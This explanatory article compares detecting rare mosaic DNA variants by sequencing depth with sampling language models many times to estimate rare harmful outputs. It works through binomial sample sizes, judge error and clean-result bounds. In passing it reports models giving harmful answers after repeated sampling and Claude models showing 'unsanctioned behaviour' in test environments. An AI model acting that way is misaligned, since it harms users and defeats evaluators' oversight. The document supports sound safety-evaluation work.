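# Detecting rare mosaic variants in DNA and rare harmful outputs in language models: what the statistics of sequencing depth imply for sampling a model

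## Reading DNA and sampling a model: the common counting problem

A mosaic variant is a change in DNA that arose after conception and is present in only some of a person's cells. To find one, geneticists read the same position in the genome many times and decide whether the few readings that differ are real or are sequencing errors. People who test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a similar problem. A model may give a harmful answer to a request once in 1,000 times, and a tester who looks at ten answers will almost certainly see no harmful ones.

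Geneticists have measured in some detail how many readings they need, how much evidence should count as a detection, and when extra readings stop helping. It is less clear how much of this holds for language models. No published work seems to make the comparison in full, so the pairings in the table below are inferences from each field's separate findings.

### How a mosaic variant arises

Every cell in the body descends from one fertilised egg and starts with the same genome of about three billion positions, in two copies, one from each parent. *Somatic mutations and genome mosaicism in aging and disease* (Pan, Maslov and Vijg, 2026) cites an estimate that one common kind of DNA damage, the loss of certain letters, happens roughly 10,000 times per cell per day. Cells repair nearly all of this damage, but occasionally a repair goes wrong or a dividing cell miscopies a letter, and the change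 becomes permanent. A mutation in an egg or sperm ends up in every cell of the child, while a mutation in one cell of an embryo, or of an adult's liver, passes only to that cell's descendants, making the body a mosaic of genetically different cells.

Geneticists express how common such a change is as its variant allele fraction (VAF), the share of DNA copies at a position that carry the variant. The VAF is usually half the share of cells that carry it. For example, 100 cells hold 200 copies of the position. If 2 of the cells carry the change, each on one of its two copies, the VAF is 2/200, or 1%. *Identification of Novel Mosaic Variants in Focal Epilepsy-Associated Patients’ Brain Lesions* calculates the fraction of mosaic cells by doubling the VAF measured from the reads.

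In *Detecting low-allele-fraction mosaic mutations*, Ha, Maziec and colleagues (2026) used this arithmetic to design a test sample. They mixed 2% melanoma cells with 98% normal blood-derived cells from the same man, so a melanoma mutation on one chromosome copy should appear at a VAF of 1%, and a mutation on both copies at 2%. This calculation assumes two copies per cell, but melanoma cells often have more or fewer, so the team based its later analyses on measured rather than theoretical VAFs.

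Variants in real tissue are nearly as hard to detect as those in the mixture. In *Integrated map of somatic mosaicism across human tissues in 25 individuals*, Gordenin, Sauty and colleagues (2026) sequenced up to 20 tissues from each of 25 deceased donors. Outside sun-exposed skin, the single-letter variants they detected had a median VAF of 3.4%. This figure overstates the typical VAF, because it includes only variants common enough to detect. Using duplex sequencing, a more accurate method that checks both strands of a DNA molecule, they found about 550,000 variants, most of which ordinary sequencing had not detected.

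### Reads, depth and variant callers

A laboratory usually starts with DNA from many cells at once, breaks it into fragments and sequences the fragments. A read is one sequenced copy of a stretch of DNA, about 150 letters long on common short-read machines. Sequencing depth is the number of reads that cover a position, so 300× means 300 reads. Each read is in effect a random draw from the copies in the tissue, and the share of reads with the variant is an estimate of the VAF.

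The expected number of variant reads is depth times VAF. Ordinary whole-genome sequencing has a depth of about 30×, so an inherited variant on one of the two copies appears in about 15 reads and is easy to detect. A mosaic variant at 10% VAF appears in about 3 reads. At 1% VAF, the expected number is 0.3, so usually no read contains the variant.

Three reads may not be enough, because sequencing machines make errors. Ha and colleagues put the error rate of current machines at roughly one wrong letter in a thousand. At 30×, about 3% of positions, or some 90 million across the genome, will have at least one wrong letter, so a single odd read is almost worthless as evidence of a variant.

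A variant caller is software that works out from the reads whether a variant is really there. Its calling threshold is the least evidence at which it reports one, which can be a read count, a VAF or a score. One of the twelve pipelines that Ha and colleagues compared, from the New York Genome Center, required at least four variant reads. At 30×, a variant at 10% VAF appears in only three reads on average. *The Contribution of Mosaic Variants to Autism Spectrum Disorder* adds that many standard callers assume a person has two copies of the genome, so they expect a variant in about half the reads or in all of them, and three in thirty fits neither pattern. Ha and colleagues conclude that 30× lacks the sensitivity to detect variants below 10% VAF, which is where most mosaic variants lie.

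Sequencing can miss a variant because the reads don't include it, or because the variant caller discards it even though the reads include it. Someone testing a language model can miss a harmful output in the same two ways, and each requires a different remedy.

### Why one prompt gives many responses

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and typically draws the next token at random from them. Then it repeats the process with the new token added to the text. The conversion uses a setting called temperature. If token i has score z(i) and the temperature is T, then

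p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example in which a model continues "The dog chased" from a vocabulary of three words, with scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 66%, 24% and 10%. Halving the temperature raises "cat" to about 86% by the formula (the paper rounds it up to 90%) and lowers "car" to 2%. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 19%. A low temperature therefore concentrates the draws on the most likely word, and a high one spreads them out. A temperature of 1 uses the model's learned distribution "without modification" (*Reliability Under Randomness*, 2026).

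A model can always take the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding or temperature 0, but this tends to produce bland or repetitive text. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) gives that as the reason for sampling in open-ended writing. Some commercial models also don't let the tester choose the temperature. According to AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, that Anthropic model accepts only a temperature of 1.0 or no temperature setting on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list temperature among the settings that can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* recommends leaving temperature at 1.0.

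One unlikely token near the start of a response can change the rest of it, for example from a refusal to an answer. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens. He ran 876 harmful prompts through four fairly small models, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and had another model label every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label changed from one seed to another rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. The share at temperature 0 should be zero, and Larsen attributes the 5.1% to small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations and to inconsistent labelling. The increase with temperature is not an "error" in the sequencing sense, because the model is sampling as designed.

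### The judge and the harm rate

The judge is the person or, far more often, the model that decides which responses are harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a judge that gives each response one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.75 or more as harmful. That cut-off is a choice, like the four-read cut-off for a variant caller.

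The harm rate is the true fraction of responses that are harmful. For a single prompt, it is the probability that a response is harmful, and for a stated set of prompts, it is the average of those probabilities. A tester who samples one response per prompt can estimate the average fairly well but learns almost nothing about any one prompt, because the observed rate for that prompt can only be 0 or 1, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out.

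In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave 5,694 prompts to Google's small model Gemma 3n E4B, first with 5 responses per prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150. The harm rate over the whole set was 0.63% both times, but the number of prompts with at least one harmful response rose from 84 to 290. Unlike a VAF, the share of prompts that ever fail keeps rising as the tester draws more responses, so it means little without the number of draws. Angell and colleagues saw the same effect on a larger scale. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one greedy response to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. After 10,000 random responses to each, 74% had at least one.

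### Where the two problems line up

| DNA sequencing | Model testing | Does the match hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Response | Yes, for counting: each is one draw |
| Sequencing depth | Number of responses to a prompt | Yes, as long as the draws are independent |
| VAF | Harm rate | Doubtful: a VAF is a share of physical DNA copies, while a harm rate shifts with the settings and the wording |
| Base-calling error (the machine reads the wrong letter) | Judge error | Doubtful: a DNA letter has one right answer, while people disagree about what is harmful |
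| Genome position | Prompt or behaviour | Doubtful: the genome is a finite list, and nobody can list every prompt |

The doubt about harm rates is serious. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. By contrast, the DNA in a tissue sample stays the same however the laboratory tests for a variant.

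To check for judge error, Larsen had two different models label the same responses. They agreed on 89% of them, but chance would produce much of that agreement because most responses were plain refusals. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62.

Positions in the genome differ from one another, and prompts differ at least as much. In *Assessment of parental mosaicism rates in neurodevelopmental disorders*, both depth and noise varied from position to position, and the researchers called a variant only where a parent's VAF was significantly higher than in 46 control samples sequenced at the same position. Among Larsen's prompts, labels were unstable for 89% of those about copyrighted material and for none of the 15 about self-harm.

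### Right and wrong calls

Both fields score their detectors with the same few quantities. Broadwater and Broadwater checked their automated judge against one of the authors, who labelled 200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

| | Human label: harmful | Human label: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 73 | 17 |
| Judge: harmless | 23 | 87 |

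Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the procedure detects, here 73 of 96 (76%). Precision is the share of reported cases that are true, here 73 of 90 (81%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the procedure wrongly flags, here 17 of 104 (16%). All three take the human label as the truth.

None of these figures transfers reliably from one sample to another. The 16% cannot apply to the whole Gemma run, in which the judge classified only 0.63% of responses as harmful. The human rated nearly half of the 200 responses harmful, and that sample presumably included far more borderline cases than the full run. In genetics, sensitivity also depends on the sample. *Scalable and comprehensive mosaic variant calling using DRAGEN* reports a sensitivity of 82% and a precision of 99% for one caller at 240×, but those figures cover inherited and mosaic variants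 together. For mosaic variants alone, sensitivity was 84% at a VAF of about 4% and roughly 6% at 0.8%. Sensitivity is therefore of little use for judging how well a method detects rare events unless it is reported with the VAF or, for a model, the harm rate.

### Three views on measuring rare outputs

One view is that testers should sample more responses. If sampling a response from a model is like sampling a read from DNA, then the arithmetic geneticists used to raise sequencing depth from 30× to 300× also gives the number of responses a test needs, and most current tests use far too few.

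Others would first improve the judges and check what they flag, and only then draw more responses. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a hundred, and a harm occurs once in a thousand, there will be about ten false flags for every harmful response. Drawing ten times as many responses also produces ten times as many false flags.

The remaining view is that testers should estimate the probability of very rare outputs by other means, because waiting for them to turn up is hopeless. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and then reweight the results to estimate the probability in the original model. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

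## First view: the arithmetic of depth carries over

A sequencing read either shows the variant or doesn't, just as a model's response is either harmful or harmless. If detection is only a matter of counting hits, geneticists and model testers can use the same formula, the binomial distribution, to decide how deep to sequence and how many responses to sample. Cancer laboratories have already based rules about depth on this formula, and a few researchers have begun to apply it to language models.

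### The chance of at least one hit

Let p be the true rate, meaning the VAF at a DNA position or the harm rate of a model, and let n be the number of reads or responses. A single draw misses with probability 1 − p. All n draws miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 0.1% of a model's responses are harmful, a sample of a thousand contains one harmful response on average but has only a 63% chance of containing any.

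To have a 95% chance of at least one hit, the tester sets (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

To have a 95% chance of at least one hit, a tester needs 299 draws at a rate of 1%, 2,995 at 0.1% and 29,956 at 0.01%. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is close to 3/p, which is enough draws to expect about three hits. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same three sample sizes for language models.

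The formula holds if the draws are independent, the rate stays the same between draws, and the variant caller or judge detects every hit and flags nothing else. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) makes the first two assumptions outright, treating each response as an independent toss of a coin with a fixed bias.

### Requiring several hits

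Laboratories seldom accept a variant on one read, since that read may be an error. When p is small, the number of hits nearly follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of hits, λ = np. The chance of at least k hits is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, λ must be 3.0. It must be 4.7 for at least two hits, 6.3 for at least three and 9.2 for at least five. Dividing λ by the rate gives the number of draws. In the table, the larger figures for two or more hits are rounded.

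| True rate (VAF or harm rate) | At least 1 hit | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 181 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 913 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,740 | 6,290 | 9,150 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,400 | 63,000 | 91,500 |

A tester who wants five hits instead of one needs about three times as many draws, not five times as many. Five harmful responses from a model support a claim much better than one does, because a person can read them and check that the judge was right.

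A threshold that is too strict for the depth can make a test miss real variants. At 30×, a variant at 10% VAF has only a 35% chance of meeting a four-read requirement like the one in the New York Genome Center's pipeline. At 300×, the variant would almost always meet that requirement.

Cabello-Aguilar, Vendrell and Solassol (2025), in *Real-World Technical Hurdles of ctDNA NGS Analysis*, use the same calculation to look for fragments of tumour DNA in blood. They require three reads that carry the variant in blood, but five in preserved tissue because chemical damage there creates false variants. For a 99% chance of at least three such reads, they recommend a depth of about 1,000× at a VAF of 1% and 10,000× at 0.1%. The formula gives roughly 840× and 8,400×, so they seem to have rounded up.

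A prenatal test shows how a higher detection threshold can offset greater depth. A pregnant woman's blood contains some DNA from the fetus, and a variant that only the fetus carries appears at half the fetal share. *Universal noninvasive prenatal diagnosis for monogenic disorders using cell-free plasma DNA* compares five depths, assuming one sequencing error per 1,000 letters. The test needs two variant reads at depths up to 150×, but three at 200× and 250×, because errors also accumulate with depth. With a fetal share of 7%, the formula gives a 97% chance of detection at both 150× and 200×. Requiring a third read cancels the benefit of the extra depth, and the researchers chose 150×.

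### The depths that clinical laboratories use

Cancer laboratories face a version of the mosaic problem because a tumour sample usually mixes mutated cells with normal ones. Perrone, Tresoldi and colleagues (2025), in *How to Read a Next-Generation Sequencing Report for AML and MDS?*, cite guidelines from the Association for Molecular Pathology and the College of American Pathologists (AMP/CAP). These recommend a depth of more than 250×, which is typically enough to detect a variant at 5% VAF. At 250×, the expected number of variant reads is 12.5, and the binomial chance of at least five is 99.5%.

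The 250-read rule also did well on real reads. *A novel colorectal cancer test combining microsatellite instability and BRAF/RAS analysis* describes an experiment on a reference sample with four variants at a known VAF of 5%. The researchers sequenced the sample three times at 2,000× to 3,000×, then drew random subsets of the reads to simulate lower depths, 1,000 times for each depth and replicate. At 250 reads or more, with a calling threshold of 1% VAF, they missed the variants 14 times, or 0.12%. The formula predicts about 3 misses in the same number of trials at exactly 250 reads, so it somewhat underestimated the miss rate, but both rates were tiny.

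Lower VAFs need far more depth. Petrackova, Vasinek and colleagues (2019), in *Standardization of Sequencing Coverage Depth in NGS*, recommend 1,650× for a VAF of 3%, with at least 30 variant reads. To see where the 30 comes from, take the 1% error rate that they use in a worked example. At 1,650×, errors alone would produce about 16 odd reads on average, and a true variant at 3% would produce about 50. A threshold of 30 lies between the two, far enough from each that errors seldom reach it and true variants seldom fall short. They calculated the depth needed for several VAFs at three levels of confidence:

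| VAF to detect | 95% detection, 5% false positives | 99% detection, 1% false positives | 99.9% detection, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30× | 31× | 61× |
| 10% | 30× | 81× | 175× |
| 5% | 124× | 288× | 562× |
| 3% | 392× | 886× | 1,650× |

If sampling noise were the only problem, going from 5% to 3% would require about 1.7 times the depth. In the last column it requires nearly three times the depth, because 3% is much closer to the error rate. Petrackova and colleagues model errors as a second binomial count with a known rate. In their laboratory the overall error was about 1.16%, slightly more than the sequencing error alone, and they raised their requirements to a depth of 2,000× and 40 reads.

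They also found that a published rule would miss many of the variants it is meant to detect. A European group that sets standards for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia recommended 100× depth and at least ten variant reads to detect mutations in the gene TP53 at 10% VAF. The expected number of variant reads at that depth is ten, so about 45% of true variants at 10% VAF would fall below the threshold. Petrackova and colleagues diluted positive samples to 10% VAF, sequenced them at 100×, and missed 6 of 20. This 30% miss rate is consistent with the prediction, but the test is weak because, with so few samples, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The mistake matters for patients because TP53 mutations guide treatment. Among 859 patients tested in their laboratory, 215 had a TP53 mutation, and in 113 of those the VAF was 10% or lower.

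At much lower VAFs, the formula looks more like an upper limit on sensitivity than a prediction of it. Tursky, Artuz and colleagues (2025), in *Error-corrected ultradeep next-generation sequencing for detection of clonal haematopoiesis and haematological neoplasms*, diluted a reference sample to known VAFs and counted a variant as detected only if it appeared in at least three distinct DNA molecules. At 500×, they detected 97% of variants at 2% VAF or above, where the formula predicts more than 99%. At 5,000× and a VAF of 0.08%, they detected 63%, where the formula predicts 76%. A laboratory that chose its depth from the formula alone would have overestimated its sensitivity, though its estimate would have been roughly right.

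Laboratories reach this depth by reading less of the genome. According to Perrone and colleagues, panels that target selected genes typically reach 500× to 1,000×. Tursky and colleagues' panel covers 75 genes and about 125,000 positions. Reading those positions at 5,000× takes less than 1% as many letters as reading the whole genome at 30×. Someone testing a model faces the same choice and could divide 30,000 responses into three for each of 10,000 prompts or 3,000 for each of ten. Only the second plan gives a 95% chance of seeing a harmful output that one of its prompts produces once in a thousand responses.

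### What a clean result proves

When a test finds no hits, the same equation gives the highest rate that remains plausible. The tester again sets (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05, but solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. No harmful responses in 3,000 draws means, with 95% confidence, a harm rate below about 0.1%.

Medical researchers have used the rule for decades. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug studies with more than 30 participants and no observed cases of a side effect. The paper also warns reviewers not to conclude from zero cases that a drug doesn't cause the effect, and tells them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

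The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the idea to any number of hits. If x of n draws are hits, the upper limit of a 95% interval is the rate at which x or fewer hits would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which x or more would occur 2.5% of the time. When x is zero, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). A tester who only wants an upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n) again. For 520 clean responses, the one-sided limit is 0.57% and the two-sided limit is 0.71%, so a report should state which one it uses.

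Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the interval to repeated responses to a single prompt. In their example, the model gave no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. The lower limit at 0.7 was therefore zero, which is uninformative because no probability can be below zero. The limits also jumped each time a harmful response appeared, so a tester who stops just before one will report a quite different interval from a tester who stops just after it.

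Clinical laboratories reason about negative results in the same way. Cabello-Aguilar and colleagues propose that a report should state the lowest VAF detectable at the depth achieved. If a sample reached 5,000× and no variant was detected, a laboratory could rule out variants at 0.2% VAF or above with 99% confidence. They require three variant reads for detection, so a negative sample might still contain one or two. This limit is therefore weaker than the one the rule of three would give for a sample with no variant reads.

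Model testers could calculate similar limits from results they already have. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports how often three of Anthropic's Claude models showed "unsanctioned behaviour" in 11 test environments. In one environment, Claude Opus 4.5 showed none in 503 samples, so by the rule of three its rate there is probably below 0.6%. That limit applies only to that environment. In another, the same model showed such behaviour in 344 of 2,420 samples, or 14%.

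Reporting that one model "never" misbehaved and another did can also greatly overstate the difference between them. In a third environment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no cases in 1,319 samples and Claude Haiku 4.5 had one in 1,496. The one-sided upper limits on their rates are similar, at 0.23% and 0.32%.

### How much a clean sheet should change a tester's mind

An upper limit doesn't measure how strongly a result favours one harm rate over another. Kaur measures this by comparing two hypotheses, that a model's harm rate is p or that it is half of p. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the riskier hypothesis divided by its probability under the safer one. A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither hypothesis.

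Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security company, which has a commercial interest in how developers test their models. But her main results are short derivations that anyone can check with a calculator, and they don't depend on the company's data. Her harm rates, which she assumes from published estimates, are the weaker part.

She first calculates how often a model with a given harm rate would pass a test with no harmful responses:

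| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful responses to StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful requests, 73% of the time. A result of no harmful responses to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, another such set, is compatible with a harm rate of up to 0.57%, or 5,700 harmful responses per million.

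Finding no harmful outputs in 520 samples also cannot reliably distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. A model with the higher rate would produce this result 59% of the time and one with the lower rate 77% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77. A tester who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 44%. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would lower that probability from 50% to about 7%.

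The most surprising of Kaur's results is that a clean sheet can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. The table shows how strongly each result favours one of the hypotheses, with her figures converted from bits to factors:

| Riskier rate against safer rate | No harm in 520 | One harm in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | 13.7 times, for the safer | 6.8 times, for the safer |
| 0.5% against 0.25% | 3.7 times, for the safer | 1.8 times, for the safer |
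| 0.1% against 0.05% | 1.3 times, for the safer | 1.5 times, for the riskier |
| 0.01% against 0.005% | 1.03 times, for the safer | 1.9 times, for the riskier |

With 520 prompts, no failures and a single failure are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the riskier rate is 0.133%. A single failure is stronger evidence below that rate, and no failures is stronger above it. Up to about 0.27%, a single failure still favours the riskier hypothesis. At 0.27% it is no evidence either way, and at higher rates it favours the safer hypothesis, because a model with the riskier rate should have failed more often. At 1%, for example, the riskier model would produce about five harmful responses and the safer one between two and three.

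Kaur adds that, regardless of these rates, a failure that testers can reproduce shows that the model is capable of the harm, while no number of clean responses can show that it isn't.

Convincing someone that a model is safe also takes more prompts than finding one harmful output. For a test that finds no harmful outputs to shift the odds towards the safer hypothesis by a factor of ten, it needs 458 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay needs about twice as many. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most that a test could feasibly use. At that limit, finding no harmful outputs can't double the odds of safety once the harm rate is below about 0.0014%, and she concludes that developers should then rely on other evidence.

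Seven of the eight public test sets she examined are large enough for more common harms, with at least the 299 prompts needed at a harm rate of 1%. The largest has 2,100 prompts, which is too few for a rate of 0.1%, and it is a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't sample harmful responses at all. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. A tester needs about 3,679 for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one has a harm rate of 0.5% and the other 1%.

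### Depth in current model tests

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi set up a formal test of the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The evaluator chooses a threshold rate in advance, runs n independent trials, counts the successes, and tests whether the true rate is below the threshold. When they applied this test to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the claims based on them.

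They also offer a way to save trials. The evaluator checks the likelihood ratio after each trial, instead of fixing n in advance, and stops once the evidence is strong enough in either direction. When the ability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. Testing many abilities at once requires more trials, since each test is another chance to wrongly conclude that an ability is absent. One of their corrections, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 20 abilities and a threshold of 0.1%, that would raise the requirement from 2,995 clean trials to 5,989 for each ability.

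Broadwater measured how much an ordinary test with few responses per prompt can miss. He first gave a set of prompts to Google's Gemma 3n E4B and sampled each one 100 times at each of several temperatures. The failure rate, which counted incoherent answers as well as harmful ones, rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. He then tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on about 225 other prompts in two ways. The shallow test took three responses per prompt at temperature 0, and the deeper one took 100 at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

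In the shallow test, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failures in three responses. By the exact formula, that result only rules out failure rates above 63% for a given pair. A prompt that fails one time in ten would still show no failures in three responses 73% of the time. In the deeper test, models with similar shallow scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

Broadwater also reports that the estimated failure probability rose with more sampling before it settled, usually after 20 to 50 responses. He concludes that shallow tests systematically underestimate risk, but his own coin-toss model doesn't predict this. With a fixed rate, an estimate of the average from three responses is noisy but not systematically low. The number of prompts that have failed at least once does rise with depth, as Broadwater and Broadwater found with the same Gemma model.

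Twenty to 50 responses are enough only when failures are common. A prompt with no failures in 50 responses could still fail as much as 5.8% of the time, and 100 clean responses lower that limit only to 3%. By the arithmetic of depth, even Broadwater's deeper test would need to be about 30 times larger to reliably find a one-in-a-thousand harm on a single prompt. For some requests, Angell and colleagues got a harmful response only after 10,000 or more draws.

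## Second view: measurement error sets the limit, whatever the depth

The binomial formula counts only true hits, but greater depth also brings more reads that show the variant letter by mistake. On the second view, these false signals limit detection. Once a variant is about as rare as the errors that resemble it, extra reads add little. Sequencing evidence supports this view strongly for some parts of the genome and only weakly for others.

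### A calling threshold, step by step

Suppose a laboratory sequences a whole genome at 300×, with a machine that gets one letter in 1,000 wrong. There are three possible wrong letters at each position. If all three are equally likely, the chance that a read shows one particular wrong letter is 1 in 3,000, and the expected number of such reads is

λ = 300 × 1/3,000 = 0.1.

The number of false reads approximately follows a Poisson distribution with this mean. *ReSeq simulates realistic Illumina high-throughput sequencing data* uses the same model, with a mean of depth times error rate divided by three, to find positions with more errors than expected by chance.

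At any one position, the chance that two or more reads show a particular wrong letter is 0.47%. A search of the whole genome covers three billion positions with three possible wrong letters each, so there are nine billion chances for errors to coincide. Multiplying nine billion by the Poisson probability of at least k false reads gives the expected number of false calls. The last two columns show how many true variants would meet the same requirement.

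| Variant reads required at 300× | Expected false calls | Variants found at 1% VAF | Variants found at 2% VAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 million | 80% | 98% |
| 3 | 1.4 million | 58% | 94% |
| 4 | 35,000 | 35% | 85% |
| 5 | 690 | 18% | 72% |
| 6 | 11 | 8% | 56% |
| 7 | 0.2 | 3% | 39% |

The laboratory has to require seven reads to call a variant if it wants to keep the expected number of false calls below one, and it then misses nearly all variants at 1% VAF. This threshold is in effect a Bonferroni correction for nine billion tests.

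Less than one false call per genome is a strict standard, and a laboratory might accept more if there were many true variants to find. *Sensitive detection of somatic point mutations in impure and heterogeneous cancer samples* (Cibulskis, Lawrence and colleagues, 2013) gives the mutation rate in cancers as 0.1 to 100 per million letters, or roughly 300 to 300,000 per genome. The 35,000 false calls under a four-read rule would be tolerable in the most mutated cancers, but they would outnumber the true variants by more than 100 to one in the least mutated.

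If all errors were random, more depth would still solve the problem. A variant at 1% VAF is 30 times as common as any particular wrong letter, so its reads accumulate much faster than the false ones. The required number of reads rises only slowly:

| Depth | Variant reads required | Variants found at 1% VAF | Variants found at 2% VAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 6 | under 0.1% | 2% |
| 300× | 7 | 3% | 39% |
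| 500× | 8 | 13% | 78% |
| 1,000× | 9 | 67% | over 99% |

Going from 300× to 1,000× increases the number of variants that real callers find at 1% VAF by much less than the factor of about 20 that this arithmetic predicts. Callers already do far better than the seven-read rule at 300×, and many of the errors that still cause false calls are not random.

### How callers manage with fewer reads

A simple count treats all reads as equally reliable, but sequencing machines give each letter a quality score that estimates the chance it is wrong. Xu (2018), in *A review of somatic single nucleotide variant calling algorithms*, describes how 46 callers use this and other evidence. One of them, LoFreq, gives every letter its own error probability, so four clear readings can count for more than seven poor ones. Another, MuTect, compares two explanations of the odd reads, either that they are all errors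 or that the variant is present at some unknown VAF. It calls a variant only if the second explanation fits much better. *Detection and benchmarking of somatic mutations in cancer genomes using RNA-seq data* gives the default threshold for its successor, MuTect2, as 6.3 on a base-ten logarithmic scale, so the reads must be about two million times more probable if the variant is real than if they are all errors.

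Callers also check where and how the odd letters appear. DNA has two strands, and a real variant should show up in reads from both, while many machine errors appear on only one. The caller in *Scalable and comprehensive mosaic variant calling using DRAGEN* feeds this kind of evidence to a trained classifier, along with letter quality and the estimated confidence that each read has been placed correctly in the genome.

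Other samples provide a further check. A panel of normals is a list of variants that a caller reports in samples from healthy tissue. If the same odd letter keeps appearing in unrelated people, it is probably an artefact or an inherited variant. Some callers also use control samples to estimate a separate error rate for each position, although Xu points out that this takes many samples. A matched control, which is a second sample from the same person, works well for tumours but less well for mosaic variants, because a mutation from early development can be present in both samples.

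Ha, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive benchmarking and guidelines of mosaic variant calling strategies*, measured how much a second sample helps. They mixed cell lines from six people in 39 combinations, so that one person's inherited variants looked like mosaic variants. They sequenced only the exome, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins. For variants below 10% VAF that were present in only one of two samples, methods that examined both samples together found 70% to 72%, while methods that called each sample separately found 1% to 6%.

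Single filters helped much less. Ha, Kang and colleagues scored callers by F1, which combines sensitivity and precision into one number between 0 and 1. They switched off 16 filters one at a time and found that each had improved the F1 score by 0.003 on average, because filters that removed many false calls usually removed many true ones too. Borrowing a feature from a different caller sometimes worked better, and in one trial removed 228 of 834 false calls but only 27 of 289,124 true ones.

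### Errors that recur at the same position

Random errors can fall anywhere, so they seldom pile up at one position, whereas systematic errors recur at the same position in read after read. Meacham, Boffelli and colleagues (2011), in *Identification and correction of systematic error in high-throughput sequence data*, distinguished systematic errors from real variants by using DNA fragments short enough for the machine to read the same letters from both ends. When the two readings of a fragment disagreed and one matched the standard human sequence, they counted the other as an error.

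About 0.26% of the paired readings contained such an error. Among 2.2 million positions with at least ten pairs, 2,116 had more errors than chance could explain, even after a Bonferroni correction. At one of them, all 11 fragments showed an error, which would have a probability of about 10⁻²⁶ if errors were random. The team then ran a second experiment on the same person. Of the positions with enough data in both runs, 1,279 had excess errors both times, compared with about two expected by chance.

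Those machines are now old, and Meacham and colleagues noticed fewer such positions in newer data, so their rate of about one in 1,000 is probably out of date. But they argue that systematic errors remain hard to tell from true variants "regardless of the extent of coverage", because deeper sequencing also exposes weaker systematic errors.

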